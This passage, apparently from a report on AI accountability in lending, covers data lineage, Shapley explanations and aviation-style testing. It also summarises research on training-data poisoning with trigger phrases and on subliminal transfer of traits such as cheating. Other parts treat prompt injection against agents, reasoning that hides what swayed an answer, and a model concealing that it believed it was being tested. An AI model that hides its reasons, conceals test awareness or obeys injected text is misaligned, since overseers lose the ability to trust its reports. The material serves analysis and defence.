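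There is no newer count. The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, still describes data lineage as a challenge. It adds that AI makes good data management more important because the quality of AI output depends on it.

These results partly support the general accountability view. If a bank's AI project fails because nobody knows where the data came from, the bank has probably neglected a duty it already had. But the results also show that a firm can have a clear standard, a deadline and an active supervisor and still not meet the standard a decade later. A board that hears "our data rules already cover AI" should ask whether the firm follows those rules for its ordinary systems.

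### When a data fault becomes a behaviour fault

A wrong entry in a lender's ledger usually harms one customer, and the lender can fix the harm by correcting the entry, but an error in training data can change how a model treats people whose own records were never wrong.

Suppose the lender trains its credit-scoring model on 100,000 past loans, of which 5% ended in default. Seasonal workers took out 2,000 of them and defaulted at the same rate. But staff recorded another 600 seasonal workers as defaulters when they had only taken payment breaks the lender had agreed to. The overall default rate in the data rises from 5% to 5.6%, which someone checking the totals could easily miss. Among seasonal workers it rises from 5% to 35%, so the model will probably learn to reject them. Correcting the 600 records will not help future seasonal applicants until the lender retrains the model.

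Banks have had this problem since they began using statistical scorecards, and the lender can manage it in the usual way. It holds the loan records, so it can find the error, correct it and refit the model. It cannot do any of this for the generative model behind its refund agent. The supplier trained that model on a vast amount of text, much of it probably from public websites, and the lender cannot trace the data back past the supplier.

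Attackers may have planted some of that text to do harm. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied how much corrupted text it takes to affect a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to corrupt, because developers train them on more text.

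Souly and colleagues tested this by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added a fixed number of documents to the training data that taught the model to produce nonsense whenever it met a particular phrase. Whether this worked depended on the number of corrupted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A few hundred were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

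The study casts doubt on a common way of checking data, but it does not establish that an outsider could easily make a current commercial model pay false refunds. The fault in the main experiment was conspicuous and fairly harmless, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

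Auditors often examine a sample of records and report the percentage that are correct. Suppose 300 documents in a collection of 10 million are corrupted, which makes the collection 99.997% clean. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has about a 74% chance of seeing none of the 300. Such a low error rate would normally be reassuring in accounts, but a model trained on this collection could still have a serious fault. BCBS 239 allows for this in principle, because it treats an error of any size as material if it could change a decision. But sampling does not work as a control when errors this rare can matter.

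### Data that reveal nothing on inspection

Even an auditor who read all 10 million documents might not find out what a model would learn from them. The best evidence comes from research on distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They often do this to make a cheaper model that keeps many of the abilities of an expensive one.

Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising side effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published on 15 April 2026. Their main experiment went as follows:

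1. They instructed a teacher model to love owls.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that contained something other than numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a student on the remaining lists. The student started as a copy of the same underlying model but never received the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal. It now chose owls much more often than before.

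*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that traits passed through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that student models could pick up violent tendencies in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the two models' common origin. Making the teacher favour owls slightly changes its internal calculations, which leaves faint patterns in the numbers it produces. A student with the same starting point can reproduce those patterns most easily by changing in the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. They also found that the preference did not pass between models with different origins, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen, which is consistent with this explanation.

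Later researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was also fragile. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in about half its answers when it had the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none.

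Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later did find the effect after retraining the whole of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different origins. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting point and order of training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

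More complex behaviour can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text, which hold more information than an ordinary data file. But another student was trained on ordinary text, a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%.

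The effect is real but depends heavily on the conditions, and nobody has shown that it has caused harm in a business. But the conditions are not unusual, since companies often use LoRA to adapt a model on a limited budget. If the lender trained a copy of a model on thousands of practice refund cases written by that same model, a compliance officer could read and approve every case and still miss a trait that the copy would acquire.

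Data could mislead a reader before this. In a scoring model, for example, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity even if nobody recorded ethnicity. A statistician can detect that link by comparing postcodes with census figures, but the numbers in Cloud's experiment have no meaningful connection with owls outside that family of models. This is good support for the view that AI breaks an assumption behind existing duties, which is that competent people can judge data by examining them.

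The best response is still an old one, data lineage, extended to include the model that produced the data. If inspecting the data reveals too little, its origin matters more, so the lender should record which model wrote any artificial training data, what instructions that model had, and whether it shares an origin with the model being trained. The lender also has to test the trained model's behaviour, because approving the data is no longer enough.

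### Text that a model may treat as an instruction

Data can influence a generative model while it is in use, as well as during training. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this is hard to prevent. It was written by David C, one of the agency's technical directors.

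SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose staff type a customer's surname into a search box on the lender's website. A careless programmer might join the surname to a search command and send both to the database as a single piece of text. If someone types text that the database interprets as another command, the database will run it. Security specialists have known about this attack, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years.

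A parameterised query is a structural fix for this flaw. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. Because the database handles commands and data differently, it only searches for the text that fills the gap, even if that text looks exactly like a command. The programmer therefore doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type.

David C argues that a generative model offers no place to make such a separation, because it processes everything as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers can mark a customer's message as "data", or train the model to prioritize the lender's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but the underlying technology does not enforce the distinction they add. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for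 SQL injection.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using powers they don't have themselves. Programmers can normally fix such a program. If they cannot fix a model the same way, the organisation has to assume that someone will eventually fool it, and has to limit the resulting harm. He advises designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct control of the model's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software. Organisations should also log failed attempts to use the tools, since attackers often need several tries. If the remaining risk is still too high, a generative model may be the wrong choice for the task.

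One rule he recommends is that a model should have no more power than the person whose text it is reading. One of the lender's customers can view her account and request a refund, but she can't approve the refund. Under this rule, an agent that has read her message shouldn't be able to approve the refund either. The agent could prepare the request, and ordinary software would check the ledger before any money moved.

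The rule also affects the lender's own files. In ordinary software, permission to edit a document is separate from permission to change the program. The refund agent acts on the notices it retrieves, so anyone who can edit the notices folder can change how the agent behaves, maliciously or by forgetting to remove an old notice. The lender should control who edits that folder about as strictly as it controls who changes its software.

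David C also fears that companies will repeat what happened with SQL as they add generative AI to most of their applications. Many websites came to depend on SQL before their programmers had dealt with the flaw, and it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks before safer methods became standard.

### An old principle without its usual control

A supporter of general accountability can reply that "never trust input" is one of the oldest rules in computer security. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this by grouping prompt injection with SQL injection and the memory errors that attackers exploited in the 1990s. In each case, a single channel carried both commands and data with nothing to keep them apart. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with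 memory errors, and estimates that defences against those errors took about three decades to mature.

The reply is correct about the principle, since the lender already had a duty to stop outsiders from controlling its systems and that duty does not need rewriting for AI. But the same two papers support the NCSC's argument that the usual control is missing. SQL has a strict grammar, so a database can tell where a command ends, while ordinary language has no equivalent. The work on inseparability includes a formal argument that current model designs cannot fully separate instructions from data, and it treats a redesign as a long-term project.

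The refund agent would also be useless if customers' messages couldn't influence it. "Your website was down when I tried to pay" is a reason to check for an outage. "A manager has already approved this" might be true, a lie, or an attempt to give the agent an order. A clerk faces the same uncertainty, so companies make the clerk confirm the approval elsewhere. The staff analogy is more helpful here than the database analogy because companies can't make clerks impossible to deceive.

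Research in 2026 has improved the defences without overturning the NCSC's conclusion. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary, and stronger separation as a direction for research. At a security conference in June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. In August the NCSC was still urging organisations to isolate agents, oversee them and tightly control their access, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

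The lender can't use some of the stronger defences. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI that screens job applications, finds that the best-supported way to separate instructions from data is to train the model to follow instructions from one channel only. A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it that way, so it has to rely on the software around the model. Filters for suspicious messages are easier to add, but they can also block honest customers. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter whose developers measured this problem by testing it on harmless messages that contained suspicious words.

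Other defences do offer guarantees, but only that an agent will follow a policy written in advance, as *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* points out. The lender could write the policy "refund a late fee only if the ledger shows that the fee was charged in error", and software could enforce it whatever a customer wrote. A policy would be much harder to write for the widow who asks for a refund on her late husband's account, because the right answer depends on what she says and whether it is true. For requests like hers, the lender can have an employee decide, or let the agent decide and accept that some people will deceive it.

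## Explaining a decision

The lender turns down a van driver's application for a £6,000 loan, and he asks why. An engineer, a complaints handler and a director could give him quite different answers, all of them true, because "explanation" can mean at least four things.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| General account | How does the system turn applications into decisions? | Developers, the staff who check models, supervisors |
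| Reasons for the result | Which facts about this applicant led to the refusal? | The applicant, complaints staff, a court |
| Counterfactual | What change would have led to an approval? | An applicant deciding what to do next |
| Justification | Why was it reasonable to rely on the system for this kind of decision? | Directors, auditors, regulators, a court |

An organisation may be able to explain a decision but not justify it, or the reverse. Australian officials could explain any Robodebt calculation, but they could not justify using yearly income to judge fortnightly benefits. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they were justified because they had good evidence that it did.

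Regulators don't use the term consistently either. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, collects several definitions. US banking agencies ask how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to a general account. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asks whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its result. So a supplier that calls its model "explainable" may be offering an explanation that wouldn't help the driver.

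### Reasons from a scorecard

If the lender uses a points-based scorecard, it can answer him easily. Statisticians set the points by studying past loans, and an applicant needs at least 100 out of 170.

| Factor | The driver's record | Points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | Two | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Time in current job | Four months | 10 | 40 | 30 |
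| Debts compared with yearly income | 45% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Time at current address | Six years | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 75 | 170 | 95 |

He lost the most points for missed payments and the next most for his short time in the job. The scorecard also shows what would have changed the decision. He would have scored 120 with no missed payments or 105 with a long record in the job, and either would have got him the loan. Clearing his debts would have raised his score only to 95.

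Even here, the lender has chosen to compare him with a perfect applicant. Suppose it instead compared him with the average successful applicant, who scores 50 for missed payments, 20 for time in the job and 35 for debts. He would then fall short by 35, 10 and 15 points, so his debts would become the second reason and his time in the job the third. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but the scorecard does not determine which comparison is right.

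### Dividing up a complex model's estimate

A complex predictive model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that no table of points can show. Missed payments, for example, might matter much more for someone with large debts than for someone without them. Developers often explain such a model's results with Shapley values, which are based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference between his estimated risk and the average. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey in which SHAP, a technique based on this method, is among those that UK financial firms use most.

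The contribution of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of factors, S is any set of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's estimate when it uses the applicant's own values for the factors in S and averages over other people's values for the rest. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each factor makes to the estimate when it is added.

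This example uses a model with only two factors to keep the arithmetic short. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender declines anyone whose estimated chance is above 10%.

| Facts about the driver that the model uses | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Missed payments only | 9% |
| Debts only | 7% |
| Both | 17% |

With two factors, every weight in the formula is one half:

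- Missed payments: ½ × (9 − 5) + ½ × (17 − 7) = 7 percentage points
- Debts: ½ × (7 − 5) + ½ × (17 − 9) = 5 percentage points

The contributions add up to 12 points, the gap between 5% and 17%. But on their own, the two factors add only 4 and 2 points. The other 6 come from their combination, and the formula splits these equally between the two factors. The final contributions don't show that split.

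The driver could also misread these numbers. If he subtracts the 5 points for his debts from 17%, he gets 12% and may conclude that paying them off would not have helped. To find out, the lender has to rerun the model with different facts. If it estimates 8% for someone with his missed payments but ordinary debts, then paying off debt would have got him the loan.

An exact calculation for a model with 30 factors involves more than a billion sets, so the software usually has to approximate. Averaging over other people's values can also create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations from SHAP and similar techniques may misrepresent the model's decision, and that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Still,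 these techniques work by running the model itself, so an auditor with access to the model can repeat the calculation and challenge the choices behind it.

### A rationale from a generative model

The lender could instead give the driver's whole file to a generative model. The output recommends a refusal and includes an explanation that his two missed payments and recent job change suggest financial strain. This explanation is easier to read than a table of Shapley values, but it may not describe the cause of the refusal.

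The model wrote that rationale as it writes any text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A remark about missed payments is plausible for any declined applicant who has missed some. Nothing in the process compares the remark with the calculations behind the recommendation. If the file also contains a note from a branch employee saying "I'd decline this one", the note might change the recommendation from approval to refusal without the model ever mentioning it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can affect the result, but the note can still affect it too.

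Researchers call a model's stated reasoning "faithful" if it describes what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding hints, such as a supposed expert's opinion, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of faithfulness.

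Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts those results and ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer.
3. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times.
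4. Another AI model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests this was partly because the new hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader standard. A different method of judging raised the overall rate to 83%. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a model would misreport its reasons in a real lending decision. But in both studies, models often left out something that had changed their answer.

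Models acknowledged a hint 79% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, 54% when it was an expert's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim about their own earlier answer. This is a problem for the lender because loan files are full of colleagues' opinions and earlier decisions.

Young also compared the reasoning that models write while working on a question with their final answers. A keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The search was crude, since a model can mention a hint without relying on it. But a lender would be most likely to copy the final answer into a letter, so staff who want to know what influenced the model should at least keep and read the reasoning too.

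Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints planted by researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and supports each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

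### Looking inside the model

Newer models may reveal even less in their written reasoning, because they can do more without writing anything down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

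Interpretability researchers try to avoid this difficulty by studying a model's internal calculations directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to break a model into understandable parts and fully describe how they work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

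*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the model under study. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a description in words, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain real information about them. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool helped uncover cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

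A tool like this might show that the model's internal activity reflected the branch employee's note when it assessed the driver. That would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't establish the reason for the refusal, because information can be present in that activity without affecting the decision. The tool's training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could include plausible details that were never in the activity. A more basic problem is that a company that rents a model usually can't see its internal activity. To use the tool, the lender would have to run an open model, and the team has released versions for some of those.

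Some researchers are more hopeful about a general account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most of the neurons, or small calculating units, in even very large models. His evidence includes an old image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, nearly all of them did. If he is right, researchers gave up on a full account too early. But even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, it would still take a lot of work to tell the driver why the model recommended a refusal.

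### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

US law would require a lender to give the driver specific reasons. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender cannot just say "you failed to reach our qualifying score." It has to give the principal reasons. If it used a scoring system, those reasons must be factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to credit.

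The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for Regulation B, ruled that lenders must send these notices when they use AI, even if another company supplies the model, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. The ruling interpreted an existing duty, so withdrawing the ruling would not remove that duty.

In April 2026 the CFPB published changes to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that put a protected group at a disadvantage. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and set new limits on credit programmes for particular groups. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* reports that the CFPB's own summary covers the same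 three subjects. The duty to give reasons is not among them, so it still applies. But the reasons are now less useful to applicants, because someone who learns that a postcode counted against him can no longer use the effects test in Regulation B to argue that the factor disadvantages an ethnic group.

A scorecard makes this duty easy to meet. Shapley values can also help a lender meet it, provided the lender can defend its choice of comparison and checks that the reasons are stable. A generative model's rationale is not enough by itself, because the lender would not know whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The lender could still have a generative model write the letter if a scorecard made the decision and ordinary software supplied the reasons.

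Congress wrote the duty to explain decisions for loan officers and early scorecards, but it still rules out the least reliable kind of explanation without mentioning generative AI. This is good evidence for the general accountability view. European data protection law instead gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

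### What could stand in for an explanation

Bank supervisors have a harder problem, because their rules often implicitly require that someone can explain a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, as they stood in 2025. The guidelines cover model risk management, which is how banks develop, check, monitor and govern their models. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly. But supervisors commonly expect directors to understand models well enough to challenge them, developers to document the theory and logic, and independent staff to judge whether the design is sound. US supervisors also expect the people who use a model to question its assumptions when the results look odd. A bank can do little of this for a generative model if the supplier won't disclose how it trained the model.

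The guidelines require more for riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain will often count as riskier. The demand for explanation is therefore strongest for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, but it is also sensible, since a bank that can't explain a model ought to do more before relying on it. Regulators differ on how strictly to apply this demand when the model comes from a supplier. The US and Japanese guidelines let banks adapt their checks to the information they can get. The UAE's central bank says that firms must not consider a model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Read literally, that would exclude almost every commercial generative model.

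The BIS paper proposes that regulators could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanation, if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler models. The bank would have to justify its choice by comparing the models under varied conditions. It would also have to accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether results are stable, closer monitoring, human oversight, and automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. Where a bank uses a model to calculate how much capital it must hold, regulators could restrict the model to certain kinds of lending or set a minimum for the result.

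These measures, including the testing, help a bank justify using a model, but they do not explain individual results. They may satisfy a director or a supervisor, who mainly wants to know whether the bank could reasonably rely on the model, but they would not satisfy the driver, who wants to know what counted against him. An exception of this kind would therefore suit a model that picks out transactions for staff to investigate much better than one that refuses loans. The gain in accuracy from using a complex model may also be small. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which cautions that complex models do not always predict better than ones people can understand.

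### People and old programs are hard to explain too

Supporters of general accountability can fairly ask why a model should face a stricter test than a loan officer, whose decisions nobody can trace through the brain. *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that many complex behaviours have resisted explanation in terms of brain mechanisms, and suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of "understanding". People also give false reasons without meaning to. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left, but hardly anyone accepted that position had affected the choice.

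So accountability can't depend on a full explanation of how the decision-maker works inside. A court asks the loan officer for reasons, then compares them with the file and with how the officer treated similar applicants. The lender can do the same with a model. It can also run the driver's file many times with and without the branch employee's note, as with the refund agent and the January notice. The lender couldn't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the file.

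The comparison with people does not make the model's rationale trustworthy, though. Managers have spent their lives judging other people's excuses, but they have very little experience judging a model's explanations.

Old programs are a weaker comparison, because an engineer with enough time and the right records can trace a particular result through the code and data. That holds even for a bank that depends on millions of lines of code whose programmers retired long ago, and where perhaps none of the staff can explain the program as a whole. Sub-postmasters could not get Horizon's results explained mainly because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. The lender could have every number in a generative model and a complete log of the case, and its engineers still might not be able to work out why the model recommended turning the driver down.

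## Testing before release

If nobody can work out why a model reached a particular result, its owner has to judge it by how it behaves, and much of that judgement happens before release. Engineers who build critical software test every part of the code, but they also trace it back to written requirements and have someone independent review the work. A trained model has much less to trace and review, so its owner relies more on tests.

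### How aviation approves software

Aviation has the best-known version of this method. Regulators in the US and Europe accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard for onboard aircraft software from the US standards body RTCA. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and Level D only 26.

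Many of these objectives concern written requirements. A requirement for an aircraft system leads to requirements for its software, then to more detailed ones, and finally to code and tests. Engineers record the links in both directions. A reviewer can follow them forwards to check that every requirement has code and a test, and backwards to find code that doesn't trace back to any requirement. Engineers must justify or remove that code because it might do something unexpected in flight.

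"Coverage" measures how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose the lender's payment software pays a refund only if the ledger shows an error and the amount is £200 or less. Under Level C, tests must run every statement in the program. Level B also requires tests to make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. The refund rule needs three tests for this, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition false. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can be enough because engineers can see the structure of the rule.

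At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do many of the checks. A programmer who misread a requirement while writing the code would probably misread it again while writing the test. Banks do something similar for their models and call it validation.

### Where tracing stops

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer trains a neural network to find the runway in camera images. The manufacturer can still write a requirement, such as detecting the runway from five kilometres away in daylight, and can still trace the code that runs the network to its requirements. But the network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set in training, and no particular group of them exists to meet that requirement. Engineers therefore can't look for numbers that serve no requirement, as they would look for unexplained code.

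Coverage, the share of code that tests run, is also a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. The program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can run nearly every line. The manufacturer could reach 100% coverage without knowing whether the network recognises a wet runway. Independent reviewers can examine the data and test results, but they can't read the trained numbers as they would read code.

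In November 2025 the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed different evidence in draft specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, including systems built with supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

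The method comes from EASA's concept paper on machine learning, where the agency calls it "learning assurance". For the runway detector, the manufacturer would do roughly the following:

1. Define the conditions in which the network may operate, such as distance, light, weather and type of runway.
2. Show that the data cover those conditions in realistic proportions, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
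3. Document the training, and estimate from unseen images how well the network will perform in flight.
4. Check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the version the engineers trained.
5. Limit the remaining risk, for example by switching to a conventional system when conditions fall outside the defined range.

The requirement now leads to data and measured performance instead of lines of code. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the 2025 proposal as new requirements rather than an adaptation of existing regulations, which sounds like the view that AI oversight needs its own principles. But EASA expects the proposal to maintain aviation's current level of safety. Manufacturers would still be accountable for that level of safety but would have to support it with different evidence.

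The approach depends on describing the operating conditions in advance, which is feasible for a runway camera but much harder for an agent that accepts any message a customer writes. A proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to "advanced automation" that may run with no user present.

### How many tests are enough

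Without code to trace, the lender needs to know how much it can learn from tests alone. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability, p, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

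(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, n must be at least about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
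| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If the limit is one serious error in 10,000 requests and the refund agent really makes one in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a serious error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system like this, which fails at about half the permitted rate. For such a system to pass about four times in five, the lender would need a test with roughly 200,000 trials that allows up to 12 failures. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every trial. Because this takes so long, the paper recommends combining the method with simulated tests.

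Ordinary software faces the same limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined programs that control aircraft. A common target is less than one crash-causing failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and showing with 95% confidence that a program meets the target requires testing it for three times as long. Even with a thousand computers running in parallel, the tests would take more than 300 years.

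Butler and Finelli looked at two ways to avoid such long tests. They found that the first, extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, still required far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among the versions' outputs. That helps only if the versions rarely fail together, and proving this takes about as much testing as before. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together much more often than expected by chance.

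Testing alone has never been enough to justify the most critical software, with or without AI. Aviation accepts ordinary programs because engineers can also examine the requirements and the code. Most of that evidence is missing for a generative model, so its owner can justify using it only for tasks where a modest failure rate is acceptable. Handling refunds may well be such a task. If the lender can tolerate one serious error in 1,000 requests, it needs about 3,000 trials, which is feasible, but nobody could run enough trials to justify putting the same model in charge of an aircraft's controls.

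### What makes a trial representative

The 3/p rule works only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. For the credit-scoring model, the lender can come fairly close to meeting these conditions because every application has the same fields and past applications show which combinations are common.

Customers can write anything to the refund agent, so its testers have no complete list of cases to draw from. If they make 30,000 messages by changing the names and amounts in 100 templates, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than to 30,000. Their messages may also be clearer than those real customers write. Suppose one customer in ten writes a confused account of several payments at once, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong but almost none of the rest. Its real error rate is about one in 200, but testers who use only clear requests could conclude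 that it is below one in 10,000.

A customer who always writes in that confused way would face an error rate of 5%, so a single average also hides differences between people. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this claim in its title.

Developers of generative models often deliberately test them with difficult or hostile prompts. Such tests help find weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried an alternative at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations that the company had stripped of identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply, and had a new model write one instead. An automated grader then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the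 new model's release, the researchers compared these forecasts with its behaviour in real conversations.

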